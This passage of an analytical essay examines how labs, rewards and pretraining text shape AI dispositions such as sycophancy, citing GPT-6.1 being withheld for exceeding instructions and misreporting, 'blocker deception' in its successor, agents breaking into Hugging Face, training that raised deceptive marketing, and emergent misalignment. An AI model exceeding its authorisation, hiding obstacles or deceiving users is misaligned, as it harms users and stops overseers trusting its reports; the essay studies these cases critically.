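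The account based on intentions predicts this decision well. The metrics account can also explain it, because an alignment test is a metric and the model failed it. But if alignment tests count as metrics, the metrics account predicts almost nothing. GPT-6.1 did better on some measures and worse on others, and we can't work out which of them would determine the decision just from knowing that OpenAI follows its metrics.

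The market account also remains possible. Business customers have good reason to avoid an agent that exceeds its instructions and then misreports what it did. The decision also followed a summer of publicity about AI agents breaking into other organisations' systems, so another incident could have been very expensive. Even if the standard loses the lab money this month, it may make up the loss over a year.

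OpenAI also gave up less than it may seem. The company planned to keep using the same base model, and it published the successor's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on November 17, seven weeks after cancelling GPT-6.1. The card has a section on "blocker deception". According to the company's launch announcement, the new models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than GPT-6 Astra, but in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work. OpenAI released them with extra instructions in its coding tool that reduce such omissions. So the standard delayed a launch by several weeks, but it didn't require the next model to be better in every respect.

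OpenAI had accepted another delay that summer, after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks, held back certain larger reinforcement learning runs for longer, and restarted a large run on August 28. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) notes that Anthropic had insisted days earlier that its safety measures were good enough to carry on, and that both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. OpenAI therefore stopped some of its work while its main rival did not. But like the rollback, the pause came after a public failure, when caution also helps a company's reputation.

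### Incentives, goals and survival

People who say AI labs aim at profit or attention may mean any of three things, and evidence for one is often not evidence for the others.

An *incentive* is a feature of an agent's situation that makes one action benefit the agent more than another. A parking fine gives a driver an incentive to move her car, but she doesn't have the goal of pleasing the council and would leave the car there if there were no fine. Likewise, a laboratory that needs billions from investors has an incentive to gain users, whatever its ultimate goal is.

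A *goal* belongs to the agent and explains what it does across many situations. The test is whether the agent would still pursue something that no longer helped it get something else. Kenton and colleagues applied this test to a mouse, which would stop adapting to the ice if its position no longer affected whether it got the cheese. Similarly, if a laboratory had guaranteed funding for ten years and still tried to increase its daily users, usage would be one of its goals. If it lost interest, usage was only a means of getting funds.

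No one can run that experiment on OpenAI, but its history suggests how an incentive can turn into a goal. The company began in 2015 as a non-profit. In early 2023 it started to track ChatGPT's usage closely, which was controversial. Turley recalls colleagues asking, "Why would it matter if people use the thing or not?" OpenAI then hired thousands of people, many of them from large technology companies that try to keep users looking at a screen. By October 2025 it had a numerical target for daily users. Employees can pursue such a target without thinking about the investors who made it necessary, and might keep pursuing it for some time even if money were no longer a problem.

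Incentives can also influence a safety standard without replacing the goal behind it. AiNews quotes a clause in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for severe risks. Under the clause, the company "may adjust" its own requirements, after rigorous checks, if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. A laboratory that sincerely cares about safety could adopt that clause, because its own restraint may achieve less when a rival shows none. But the clause makes the standard depend partly on what competitors do.

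*Competitive selection* can change an industry even if no laboratory responds to incentives. Suppose five cautious laboratories and five flattering ones each have 10 million users. The cautious ones grow by 10% a year and the flattering ones by 50%, and none of them changes its methods. After five years the cautious laboratories' share of users has fallen from 50% to about 17%. The typical chatbot now flatters people because the laboratories that already did so grew faster, even though it would look as if the industry had decided to flatter people.

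How to change a laboratory's behaviour depends on what drives it. A fine or a subsidy can quickly change the behaviour of a laboratory that merely responds to an incentive, but one that has made growth its goal will look for a way round the fine. If competition is removing firms with other goals, persuading one laboratory to be more careful will achieve little, because its customers will go to another.

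The evidence for incentives is good, but the evidence for competitive selection is much weaker. Jackson argues that companies trailing the leaders, such as Google, SpaceXAI and Meta, have huge incentives to ignore safety concerns and release their latest models. That argument is about what existing firms might do, whereas selection requires careful firms to shrink or disappear. A few users threatening to leave doesn't show that this is happening. The reaction to HH even suggests that flattery sometimes hurts a company in the market. The most profitable behavior may also depend on the customer, since a person who wants company might like a flattering chatbot, but a bank that wants its accounts checked would not.

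### Training models to win customers and voters

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested what happens when a model learns directly from an audience's choices. They used two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, and three tasks: selling products, writing campaign statements for candidates, and posting about news stories. Each task had 1,024 real product descriptions, candidate biographies or news articles for training and another 1,024 for testing.

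In each round the model wrote two messages about the same item. GPT-4o-mini played an audience of 20 people with different personalities, who gave their thoughts and picked the message they preferred. One training method, *rejection fine-tuning*, trained the model to imitate the message that won the most votes and discarded the other. The other method, *text feedback*, did the same and also trained the model to predict the audience's comments. El and Zou then used GPT-4o to check the models' messages from before and after training for several kinds of bad behaviour.

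Training made the models more persuasive. With text feedback, Llama's sales pitches beat those of the untrained model 55.9% of the time, where 50% would mean no improvement. Real people agreed, choosing the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%. The models also behaved worse in nine of the ten combinations of model and behaviour that El and Zou checked. For training with text feedback, the percentages of messages with each problem were:

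| Problem | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Misrepresenting a product | 0.9 | 1.3 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| Populist rhetoric in campaigns | 26.7 | 29.9 | 23.0 | 25.0 |
| Disinformation in campaigns | 5.7 | 7.2 | 5.1 | 6.4 |
| Encouraging harmful behaviour in posts | 1.6 | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| Disinformation in posts | 1.7 | 4.8 | 7.8 | 5.5 |

In one sales pitch, the trained model described a watch case as soft silicone, although the product description didn't mention silicone. In a post about a bombing, it changed the death toll from "at least 78" to 80. El and Zou had instructed the models to stay truthful.

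The trade-off between sales and honesty was less clear than El and Zou's headline figures suggest. They report that a 6.3% gain in sales came with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but those numbers come from different training methods. The version of Llama with the 6.3-point gain misrepresented products only 5.7% more often than before. Some of the increases are also small in absolute terms. If the checker judged one pitch for each test product, Qwen's misleading pitches rose from about 9 in 1,024 to 13. The rise in disinformation in Qwen's posts, from about 17 to 49, is much more convincing. El and Zou ran the checker three times, which reduces errors from the checker but not chance effects of the training seed.

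Dishonesty may have won the votes, or it may only have accompanied whatever did. Sober calls the first case selection for a trait and the second selection of it. With text feedback, Llama's misleading pitches increased by 0.3 percentage points, while its win rate rose by 5.9 points. Even if every extra misleading pitch had turned a certain loss into a win, this would explain only about a twentieth of the gain. Most of the improvement must have come from something else, perhaps livelier writing. For Qwen's posts, the extra disinformation could explain up to 3.1 of the 7.5 points gained, so it may have mattered a good deal there. Llama's posts won more votes while containing less disinformation, so posts can become more popular without becoming less honest.

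The experiment trained directly on the audience's choices. It had no safety team, no test that could block a release and no chance to improve the reward after seeing the results. It is therefore evidence about what the inner loop does when the market sets its reward and nobody interferes. OpenAI's thumbs-up signal moved GPT-4o some way in that direction, but the company could still reverse its decision. The experiment doesn't bear on competitive selection, because no company in it went out of business.

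### Could there be no single aim?

A laboratory can be one agent with several aims, just as a person can want both to finish a novel and to get some sleep. It can still be one agent if its members disagree about what it should do, as long as it can settle the disagreement. We need to explain whether its choices fit together.

Suppose that in March a lab rejects a change that would bring in 3% more users but make its model slightly more flattering. In April it accepts a change that brings in 2% more users and adds the same amount of flattery. The March decision implies that avoiding the flattery is worth more than a 3% gain in users, and the April decision implies that it is worth less than a 2% gain. If nothing relevant changed in between, no fixed trade-off explains both decisions. Many such choices would suggest that the lab has no stable aim and that its decisions depend on who attends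 each meeting.

OpenAI released HH and withheld GPT-6.1, but these decisions don't show this kind of inconsistency. They were made seventeen months apart, and a model that takes unauthorised actions can do more damage than one that overpraises a business idea. The objection to HH in 2025 came from testers' impressions, while the objection to GPT-6.1 in 2026 came from formal tests. The same people with the same priorities might well have withheld HH if it had failed a test for sycophancy.

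Both decisions fit a simple rule, which is to release the candidate that users like best among those that pass every test that can block a launch. In April 2025 no blocking test covered flattery, so the most popular candidate was released. In September 2026 the standards covered honesty and staying within authorisation, and GPT-6.1 did not meet them. Each of the three accounts has a role in this rule. Developers' intentions determine which tests can block a launch, metrics are used to compare the candidates, and the market strongly influences which of the remaining candidates is released.

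It is easy to find a rule that fits two past decisions, especially if the rule allows the list of blocking tests to change. It would be evidence against the rule if a competitor's launch led OpenAI to release a model that had clearly failed a blocking test, or if OpenAI withheld a very popular model over a fault that no test covered. The second could happen because OpenAI has promised to act on testers' impressions.

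The list is a better guide to what the laboratory wants than any single launch. If it grows after public scandals and shrinks when rivals get ahead, the market is probably shaping it. If staff add tests for problems that no customer has complained about, and those tests stop profitable releases, the developers' intentions have some independent effect. The record so far is mixed. Work on a sycophancy test had begun before HH, but OpenAI hurried to finish it only after the complaints. Tests stopped GPT-6.1 before any customer had used it, but the company had just spent a summer dealing with the consequences of its agents' behaviour.

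The lab and its algorithm together may also move towards something that neither the staff nor any written reward specifies. In 2025, OpenAI's models or plans moved towards pleasing users, first through the updates GG and HH, then through friendlier personalities after GPT-5, and then through renewed interest in user signals. Different people made these choices by different means. Pettit counts reaching the same end by various routes as part of the evidence of a goal, so perhaps the whole system was aiming at approval even while its staff wrote rules against flattery.

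GPT-5 is the main evidence against that idea, because OpenAI made its default model less validating and kept it that way while some users complained. The sample is also small, with only a handful of episodes at one company within a year, and a common incentive would produce much the same pattern without any further goal. To support the idea, OpenAI would have to close off one route to approval and the models would then have to drift back by another that nobody had planned.

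## How does credit for a model's dispositions divide?

ChatGPT's flattery in April 2025 resulted from a new reward signal, a training run that used it, and OpenAI's choice among the resulting versions. Dividing credit for the flattery would mean saying how much of it came from each. Credit here means causal explanation rather than praise or blame, in the sense that a cold night can get credit for a burst pipe.

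### Bricks and mortar

The geneticist Richard Lewontin thought that many questions of this kind have no answer. In *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (Lewontin 2006, first published in 1974), he imagines two men building a wall. If both lay bricks, we can measure each man's contribution by counting his bricks. If one mixes the mortar while the other lays the bricks, it would be silly to compare the volume of mortar with the volume of bricks. It would be just as silly to say how many inches of a man's height come from his genes and how many from his upbringing.

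The two cases differ because each bricklayer's work adds to the wall regardless of what the other man does, while mortar and bricks make a wall only together. Lewontin argues that when causes interact like this, there is no fact about how much each contributed to a single event.

The question does make sense in some cases in physics. In *Apportioning causal responsibility*, Sober (2010) asks whether a particle's acceleration is due more to gravity or to electricity. We can calculate the gravitational force from the masses and the electrical force from the charges, using a separate law for each. Suppose gravity alone would accelerate the particle by 3 metres per second squared, and electricity alone by 1 in the same direction. Together they produce 4, so gravity accounts for three quarters of the acceleration. We can divide it this way because we know what each force would do alone and the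 two effects add up.

Neither condition holds for training. A reward has no effect on a model until an algorithm trains on it, and the algorithm can't update the model without a loss or a reward, so neither the reward nor the algorithm can produce flattery alone.

Lewontin contrasts this with asking which of two alternative causes was at work, a question researchers can often answer. One person may have an unusual trait because of a single rare gene, and another because of many common genes in an unusual environment. A laboratory can similarly find out whether its model flattered people before training with a new reward began, or whether a faulty data file made it answer in the wrong language. Someone who asks how much of a fault the algorithm caused may want to know which cause was at work.

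### A new reward and a longer run

Suppose a laboratory measures how often a model flatters people who show it bad poems. It tests an old and a new reward signal, each with a little training and with a lot. The figures are invented.

| | Little training | Long training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Old signal | 10% | 8% |
| New signal | 12% | 40% |

The new signal alone raises flattery from the baseline of 10% to 12%, and longer training alone lowers it to 8%. Making both changes raises it to 40%, whereas adding the two separate effects would leave it at 10%. The difference of 30 points is the *interaction*, the part that neither change produces without the other. This might happen if the new signal slightly favours compliments and only a long run reinforces them enough to make flattery common. OpenAI's changes to GPT-4o seem to have interacted in a similar way.

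An engineer who wants to fix the final model might ask what would happen if she undid each change separately. Going back to the old signal would cut flattery from 40% to 8%, a fall of 32 points. Shortening the training would cut it to 12%, a fall of 28. These falls add up to 60 points, although flattery rose by only 30, because undoing either change removes the whole interaction and adding the two falls counts it twice.

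The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised a method in 1953 for dividing the gains from cooperation, and it can produce shares that add up. It introduces the contributors one at a time, records how much the total changes when each arrives, and averages the results over every possible order. There are two orders here:

- If the signal comes first, it raises flattery from 10% to 12% (+2), and long training then raises it to 40% (+28).
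- If long training comes first, it lowers flattery from 10% to 8% (−2), and the signal then raises it to 40% (+32).

The signal's *Shapley value* is the average of 2 and 32, or 17 points, and training's is the average of 28 and −2, or 13. If we count the signal as the human choice, people get credit for 17 of the 30 points.

The method gives each contributor its separate effect plus half of the interaction, so the signal gets 2 + 15 = 17 and training gets −2 + 15 = 13. Shapley proved that only his method satisfies a short list of conditions. One is that contributors who would add the same amount in every situation must receive equal shares. This is a rule about fair treatment, which makes sense for friends splitting a taxi fare, but nothing in the model's weights corresponds to a 15-point half of the interaction. Someone who gave two thirds of the interaction to the signal and one third to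 training would calculate shares of 22 and 8, and would still predict the same flattery in all four conditions.

The shares also depend on how we count the contributors. Suppose the new signal requires work from two teams, one to collect the ratings and another to add them to the reward, and that neither team's work has any effect without the other's. With three contributors, the method divides the interaction into thirds. The two teams get 11 points each, and training's share falls from 13 to 8, although the algorithm did the same thing in both cases.

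The labels are also doubtful, because someone at the laboratory decided how long to train, so the 13 points for "training" reflect a human choice too. The inner loop ran in all four conditions, and the experiment varied it only by running it longer. The two shares therefore compare a decision about what to reward with a decision about how long to train. No experiment could compare the people with the algorithm by removing each in turn, because removing either one would leave no trained model to measure.

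### Differences among many models

Scientists often try to avoid this problem by asking how much of the variation in height across a field of plants came from differences in fertiliser, rather than how much of one plant's height came from fertiliser. The *analysis of variance* is a standard set of methods for answering such questions. Lewontin objects that it replaces the original question with a different one, and that the answer depends on which population the scientists study.

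In the flattery example, one laboratory gives all its models long training and uses the new signal for half of them. The models trained with the new signal flatter people 40% of the time and the others 8%, so the signal accounts for all the variation. A second laboratory uses the new signal for every model but gives only half of them long training. Those with long training flatter people 40% of the time and the others 12%, so training accounts for all the variation, even though the same causes operate in both laboratories with the same effects.

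Removing a source of variation can make models differ more. Lewontin makes the same point about genes and environments. If a laboratory makes equal numbers of all four kinds of model, the variance in their flattery (the average squared distance from the mean) is about 171. If it then gives every model long training, only the signal still varies, but the variance rises to 256.

In the laboratory with equal numbers of each kind, switching to the new signal raises flattery by 17 points on average and switching to long training raises it by 13, which are again the Shapley values. Splitting the interaction evenly amounts to assuming that a model is as likely to get long training as short. In a laboratory that gives nine models out of ten long training, the new signal raises flattery by 29 points on average, so a researcher there would conclude that the signal matters much more.

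Lewontin was particularly worried that people would mistake heritability for a limit on what anyone can change. Even if all the variation in a trait comes from genes, a simple change in the environment could still transform it, which is why some inherited metabolic disorders are treatable. Likewise, if all the variation in flattery among a laboratory's models came from their random seeds, that wouldn't make flattery itself a matter of luck, because the developers might remove it from every model by changing the reward.

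Lewontin thinks the proper object of study is the *norm of reaction*, a table of the trait that results from each combination of genes and environment. The four flattery figures form a small table of this kind. The laboratory can use it to predict the effect of changing the signal, the length of training or both, and dividing the 30 points into shares would not help it predict anything more.

### Change within runs and choice among them

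People also choose among finished runs. This choice seems easier to separate from training because it happens afterwards. In 1970 the population geneticist George Price published an equation that divides the change in the average of a trait in a population into a part due to selection and a part due to changes in what members pass on. We can do something similar for training runs.

Suppose a laboratory starts four training runs from a model that flatters people 10% of the time. The resulting models do so 20%, 14%, 12% and 10% of the time, and the laboratory keeps the first. Flattery has risen by 10 points. Training accounts for 4 of those points, because it raised the average across the four runs to 14%. Selection accounts for the other 6, because the laboratory kept a model 6 points above that average.

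In symbols,

total change = E[z′ − z] + Cov(w, z′) ÷ E[w].

Here z is a run's flattery before training, z′ is its flattery afterwards, and w is 1 if the laboratory keeps the run and 0 if it doesn't. E is the average over the runs, and the covariance, Cov(w, z′), is positive when the laboratory tends to keep runs with higher z′. In this case the covariance is 1.5 and the average of w is 0.25, so the second term is 1.5/0.25 = 6.

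Training produced the variation that people chose from, so the division is less clean than it looks. If all four runs had reached 14%, the first term would still be 4, and the laboratory's choice would have made no difference. Choosing the first run also added nothing to its flattery, because that run gained all 10 points during training.

In its usual form, Price's equation gives a different answer for the same four runs. It measures how survival relates to the traits individuals had at the start, then adds the changes in the survivors. All four runs started at 10%, so selection had no differences to act on, and change within the surviving run gets credit for all 10 points. Both calculations are correct, but the first compares the surviving run with a typical finished run, and the second with its own earlier state.

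A fifth run that ended at 4% would change the first calculation again. The average after training would be 12%, so training's contribution would fall to 2 points and selection's would rise to 8. The laboratory would still release the same model, with the same history, so these numbers can't measure how that model acquired its flattery.

They do describe the effect of the laboratory's selection method. Picking one of the four runs at random would have given 14% flattery on average, so the method added 6 points. Knowing this helps the laboratory decide whether to add a test for flattery before it next chooses a run.

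### Do discarded runs explain anything about the one that was kept?

Philosophers of biology have argued since the 1980s about whether natural selection creates traits or only distributes them. Sober took the second view in 1984, using the example of a classroom that admits only children who can read at a certain level. The admission rule explains why everyone in the room can read that well, but not why Sam, one of the children, can. Sam can read because of his lessons, and he would read just as well if the school had turned him away.

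A laboratory that keeps one run in twenty is in the same position as the school. Its choice explains why it released a flattering model instead of a plain-spoken one, but not why that model's weights produce flattery, since discarding the other nineteen runs didn't change those weights. "Why does the released model flatter people?" could be about the laboratory's choice or about the weights, so people who argue about whether the company or the algorithm was responsible may be answering different questions.

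The philosopher Karen Neander replied to Sober that repeated selection does more than sort, because each round changes what can arise in the next. Suppose that to flatter people effectively, a model must first learn to recognise what they are proud of and then learn to praise them for it convincingly. A run can learn the second skill only if it starts from a model that has the first, and each run has a one in twenty chance of learning the next skill. A laboratory that trains twenty runs, keeps one that has the first skill if there is one, and trains twenty more from it has a 41% chance of producing an effective flatterer. If it continued from a randomly chosen run instead, the chance would be about 3%. The training algorithm would work the same way in both cases, but without selection the effective flatterer would probably never have existed.

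This is a good argument that selection helps explain why a trait appears at all, but Sober's view about individuals can still be right. *The Negative View of Natural Selection* (Birch 2012) sets out an argument that Sober gave in 1995 and Denis Walsh and Joel Pust later strengthened. It concerns a parent and its offspring, but it works in much the same way for checkpoints. Suppose a laboratory keeps checkpoint C, which flatters people, and starts run D from it, and D also flatters people.

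1. The laboratory's preference helps explain why D is flattering instead of plain only if D would have been plain had the laboratory preferred plain models.
2. If it had preferred plain models, it would have discarded C, or else D would have inherited C's flattery anyway.
3. D could not have started from any other checkpoint.
4. So a different preference would have meant no D, or a flattering D, but never a plain one.
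5. So the preference doesn't help explain why D is flattering instead of plain.

The conclusion is less strange than it looks, because what causes something to exist needn't explain its features. Sober pointed out that his sweet tooth explains why he has a dessert, but not why it is cake rather than ice cream.

Birch objects to the first step. Suppose he fails to reach Paris from London because there are leaves on the line and the train drivers are on strike. Clearing the leaves alone wouldn't have got him there, and neither would ending the strike alone. By the standard in the first step, neither fact helps explain why he is stuck, which is absurd. Now suppose birds would have eaten any pale moth before it could breed. A dark moth's parents could not then have been pale and still produced it, so the standard would imply, just as absurdly, that the parents' genes don't help explain the moth's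 colour.

This applies to training runs. If the laboratory always discards plain checkpoints, a plain C would never have led to D. By the standard in the first step, C's weights therefore wouldn't help explain D's flattery. But D started with a copy of those weights, so the standard must be too strict.

Birch prefers a method from the philosopher Michael Strevens. To explain why D is flattering instead of plain, we construct the most plausible story in which it is plain, then look for the events that would have to be different. If in that story the laboratory favoured plain models in earlier rounds, the laboratory's actual preference is part of the explanation.

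The third step is also weaker for models than for animals. An animal arguably couldn't have had different parents and still been the same animal. But a training run is a scheduled job, and its starting checkpoint is one of its settings. If the laboratory had kept a plain checkpoint, Thursday's run would have started from it and might well have ended up plain. Whether it would then have been the same run seems to depend on how we use the word "run". Sober's point therefore holds best for a single round of selection, in which the discarded runs explain nothing about the surviving run's weights. Over several rounds, earlier choices determine the starting weights of later runs.

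### What starts an answer and what set it up

Credit can also divide by role, which avoids the problem of measuring amounts. The philosopher Fred Dretske distinguished a *triggering cause*, which makes something happen at a particular time, from a *structuring cause*, which explains why that trigger has that effect. *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior* (Dretske, 2004) gives the example of a computer mouse. Moving the mouse triggers the cursor's movement, while the hardware and programming are the structuring causes.

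If a user pastes a poem into a chatbot and the chatbot calls her a genius, the poem is the triggering cause. The structuring causes include the reward, the training run and the decision to release that version, which together explain why poems get that response. During training, a batch of answers triggers an update, and the reward helps determine what kind of update. People who write a reward therefore structure the training process, and through it the model.

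People usually don't come first in this sequence, so we can't give them the real credit on that basis. They may have written the reward after seeing how an earlier model behaved, and that behaviour depended on an earlier run of the algorithm. The distinction identifies the part each cause played without ranking the causes.

The distinction between structuring and triggering causes can still clear up some disagreements. *Heritability and Genetic Causation* (Oftedal 2005) uses it to examine whether we can learn anything about genetic causes from heritability figures. The paper treats the philosopher Neven Sesardic as Lewontin's main opponent, and suggests that the two men have different concepts of genetic causation and different purposes in mind. Similarly, an engineer asking why Tuesday's run turned out worse than Monday's may truthfully blame the random seed, the only thing that differed,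 while a regulator asking why the company's models keep flattering people may truthfully blame the reward.

### What a disposition is for

Training can also give a disposition a function. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, starts from a common view in the philosophy of biology that an organ's function is the effect that led natural selection to preserve it. A heart's function, for example, is to pump blood.

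Butlin follows the philosopher Nicholas Shea in extending this view to learning from feedback. Training preserves some features of a system because of their effects, and producing those effects is their function. However, persisting because of an effect isn't always enough to give something a function. A leak in a gas hose might persist because the gas poisons anyone who tries to repair it, but poisoning people isn't the leak's function. Shea therefore holds that functions come only from a few kinds of process, including natural selection and learning from feedback, that build up complex abilities to bring about outcomes reliably.

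On this account, developers' wishes don't directly determine the functions of the dispositions that training produces. If thumbs-up ratings preserved a model's habit of praising poems, the function of the praise is to win thumbs-ups. When the praise wins a thumbs-up from a poet who needed criticism, the habit is working properly, even if the developers wanted honest feedback. If flattery only accompanied accuracy and didn't affect the reward, it has no function.

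Developers matter at an earlier stage. Butlin notes that every real learning process originates in natural selection or in design by intelligent agents, and so has its own function. If a laboratory sets up reinforcement learning to make a model helpful but produces one that flatters people very effectively, the habit of flattery is performing its function even though the training has failed to perform its own. This account gives both loops a definite role but doesn't assign either a percentage of the credit.

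Something can have a function without having a goal, as a heart does. Butlin argues that a system has a goal only if its learning process is sensitive to *instrumental value*, meaning that the process favours outputs because of what they make possible later. AlexNet, a 2012 program that labelled photographs, doesn't meet this condition, because its training compared each label with the correct one and no label affected which photograph came next.

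DQN, a program that learned to play Atari games from the score, does qualify. For each action a in a situation s, it stored an estimate, Q(s, a), of the total future reward. After each action it adjusted the estimate in the direction of an error,

R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a),

where R is the immediate reward, s′ is the new situation, a′ is the best action available there, and γ discounts later rewards. Suppose a move scores nothing but leads to a position worth an estimated 10 points, the discount is 0.9, and the current estimate for the move is 4. The error is 0 + 9 − 4 = 5, so the program comes to value the move more highly because of where it leads.

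Base language models have no goals in Butlin's sense, because during pretraining their predictions don't affect the text they see next. Reinforcement learning on whole answers seems to meet this requirement better, since each word a model writes becomes part of the text it continues from, and the reward depends on the complete answer. Butlin also holds that a system keeps its goals when training stops, because its outputs still result from the right kind of history. This conflicts with the causal test for agents, which a frozen model generally fails. A historical account is better for explaining where a disposition came from, and the causal test for predicting whether it will change.

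### What the training text contributes

Pretraining supplies much of the material that later training works on, though it may not give a model goals. Developers choose which texts to include, usually in enormous batches, but not the patterns that run through them. For example, characters who cheat in small ways often turn out to be villains. The millions of people who wrote the texts didn't intend to shape a chatbot.

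Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, argue that these patterns strongly influence how AI assistants behave. To predict a story, an online argument or a speech by Barack Obama, a model has to represent the beliefs, desires and personalities of the people involved. The model learns to simulate characters, which Marks and colleagues call *personas*. Post-training then refines one of them, the Assistant, whose side of the conversation the model writes. The authors present the theory as a synthesis of ideas that many others had already discussed.

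Some model behaviour is hard to explain by anything that developers rewarded. A Claude model running a vending business told a customer that it would deliver products in person, wearing a navy blazer and a red tie. In another case, researchers wrote the start of Claude Opus 4's private reasoning, a phrase about not revealing its secret goal. The model continued that the goal was making paperclips, the stock example of a misaligned goal in accounts of AI takeover. This is good evidence that the model had learned from its training text what sort of secret an AI would have, but poor evidence that it wanted paperclips, because the researchers had supplied the idea of a secret.

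According to Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, human-like behaviour appears to be the default, and the company wouldn't know how to train an assistant without it. Anthropic does train Claude to be warm and conversational, so developers still have some influence on this behaviour.

Studies of models' internal activity also suggest that post-training reuses what pretraining produced. Marks and colleagues cite work by Templeton and others that found an internal pattern associated with sycophancy. The pattern is strongly active when a model reads text in which people are sycophantic, and artificially strengthening it makes the Assistant sycophantic too. Wang and others found a pattern in GPT-4o that strongly controls emergent misalignment, the spread of bad behaviour from a narrow task to unrelated ones. The same pattern responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in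 pretraining documents. If these findings are typical, thumbs-up ratings could have produced flattery in GPT-4o by strengthening something the model had already learned from human flatterers.

The theory also offers an explanation of emergent misalignment. When training rewards an answer, the model in effect asks what sort of character would give it, and the Assistant becomes more like that character. We can illustrate this with Bayes' rule and made-up numbers. Suppose a model initially treats the Assistant as 95% likely to be conscientious and 5% likely to be malicious. A conscientious programmer leaves a security hole in 1% of answers, and a malicious one does so in 50%. After one answer with a security hole, the probability of malice is

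(0.05 × 0.50) ÷ (0.05 × 0.50 + 0.95 × 0.01) ≈ 72%.

Now suppose the user had asked for insecure code, perhaps for a class on security, and both kinds of programmer would supply it 90% of the time. Supplying it would then leave the probability of malice at 5%. Consistent with this, models trained on the same insecure code did not become broadly misaligned when researchers changed the prompts to request it. Real training may not follow Bayes' rule exactly, but the example shows why a small change in context could matter so much.

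It also means that pretraining text and reward interact in the way Lewontin described. What a model learns from a rewarded answer depends on what the text has taught it to associate with such answers. If only careful teachers had ever written insecure code, the same post-training might have produced a model with the manner of a careful teacher. The misalignment therefore can't be divided into a share from the text and a share from the later training.

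Sober's question also applies to selection in the inner loop. If post-training only selects a character that was already available, it resembles the classroom's admission rule, and the credit for the character's traits belongs to pretraining. But Marks and colleagues say that post-training both selects and refines the Assistant. They also acknowledge that post-training creates some new internal representations, and that current methods may find reused representations more easily because those are easier to interpret.

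The theory is also difficult to test. Models sometimes behave in ways that no ordinary character would, such as answering "no" when asked whether 3 + 5 = 8 and then immediately reversing the answer. Marks and colleagues suggest that the model is trying to portray a coherent Assistant and failing, as an actor might when given contradictory directions. That is plausible, but if every strange response counts as a bad performance of a human-like character, very little behaviour could count against the theory. The evidence from models' internal activity is more persuasive because it could have contradicted the theory.

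Anthropic is confident that the theory captures an important part of how current assistants behave, but unsure how complete it is. Post-training might also give models goals that don't belong to any persona. The company adds that post-training grew substantially during 2025, and that models with much more of it may become less like characters from their pretraining text. If so, reward would increasingly create new dispositions rather than strengthen old ones.

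Developers can also change the training text. Tice and others reported in 2026 that the finished assistant behaved worse when they added more descriptions of AI systems behaving badly to the pretraining data, and better when they added more descriptions of good behaviour. Anthropic has trained models on stories about admirable AI systems in a separate stage after pretraining. A developer that does this chooses part of what its models would otherwise inherit from human writing, though the stories' effect still depends on everything else people have written about machines.

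## Whose intention is at work when software chooses the experiments?

People made most of the outer-loop choices described so far, even when a script carried them out overnight. Software can make many of these choices too. Developers let programs pick numerical settings long before there were chatbots, and some now let AI agents decide which experiments to run. Such an agent is a language model that repeatedly takes an action, such as editing a file or starting a run, reads the result and decides what to do next.

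### From random settings to breeding copies

The simplest method is *random search*. A developer chooses a range for each hyperparameter, and a program tries combinations at random, without using the result of one run to choose the next. If any combination in the best 5% is good enough for her, sixty tries give her about a 95% chance of finding one, since 1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.95.

*Bayesian optimisation* uses the results of earlier runs to choose the next one. It fits a statistical model to those results to predict the score of each untried combination of settings and how uncertain that prediction is. Suppose the best score so far is 81. The model predicts 80 for combination A, give or take 1 point, and 79 for B, give or take 4. B has the lower predicted score but a better chance of beating 81 by a wide margin. If the uncertainties follow bell curves, the expected improvement is about 0.8 points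 for B and 0.08 for A, so the program tries B.

*Population-based training*, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, copies successful models along with their settings. A typical version works like this:

1. Start ten models, each with its own learning rate.
2. Train them all for a while, then test them.
3. Overwrite the weights and learning rates of the worst two with those of models picked from the best two.
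4. Multiply each copied learning rate by 0.8 or 1.2, at random.
5. Return to step 2 until training ends.

A learning rate of 0.001 might become 0.0012 after one round and 0.00096 after the next, so the final model has trained under a schedule of learning rates that nobody wrote. The process is similar to selective breeding, but no person looks at the candidates.

DeepMind later used a similar procedure to adjust rewards while training thirty programs to play capture the flag. Each program had its own internal rewards for events such as picking up the flag, and the procedure changed them according to which programs won their matches. The developers chose winning as the goal and let software set the rewards for events along the way.

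In all these methods, people still choose the score, the kinds of setting that can vary and the amount of computation. The program can't add a setting that nobody listed.

### An agent that rewrites the training code

In 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released autoresearch, a small project that removes this last restriction. An agent edits the code that trains a language model, runs it for exactly five minutes and checks whether the result has improved. The explainer *karpathy/autoresearch* puts the pace at about 12 experiments an hour, or 100 overnight.

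The score is the average number of bits needed to encode each byte of unseen text using the model's predictions. Better predictions need fewer bits. If a change lowers the score, the agent keeps it and builds on it. Otherwise, the agent restores the old code.

Garry's List describes the whole system as three files. The first prepares the data, and the agent must not edit this file. The second contains the model and its training loop, about 630 lines that the agent may edit freely. The third contains instructions that a person writes in ordinary language. According to the software company Verdent, Karpathy advises in his instructions that a tiny improvement isn't worth keeping if it makes the code ugly, but that deleting code is always worthwhile if performance doesn't drop. The agent therefore has to use some judgement, which no version of population-based training could do.

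In one session the agent ran 83 experiments and kept 15 changes. One change halved the amount of text in each batch, which allowed more updates within the five-minute limit on each experiment. A smaller batch might not have helped in a month-long run. Somebody chose the five-minute limit to keep the experiments quick, but it also influenced which changes counted as improvements.

Garry's List also writes that the agent "correctly discarded" every change it rejected, but the results can't show that. Five-minute runs are noisy, so the agent probably kept some marginal changes and rejected others by chance.

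### What the agent never tried until somebody asked

In *When does an AI metric agree with humans?* (2026), researchers used autoresearch to improve SmolLM2, a small chatbot with 360 million weights. The agent, which ran on Claude, trained the chatbot on pairs of answers to the same prompt, making the preferred answer more likely and the other less likely. Its score was the share of unseen pairs in which training had shifted the model towards the preferred answer. The untrained model counted as 50%.

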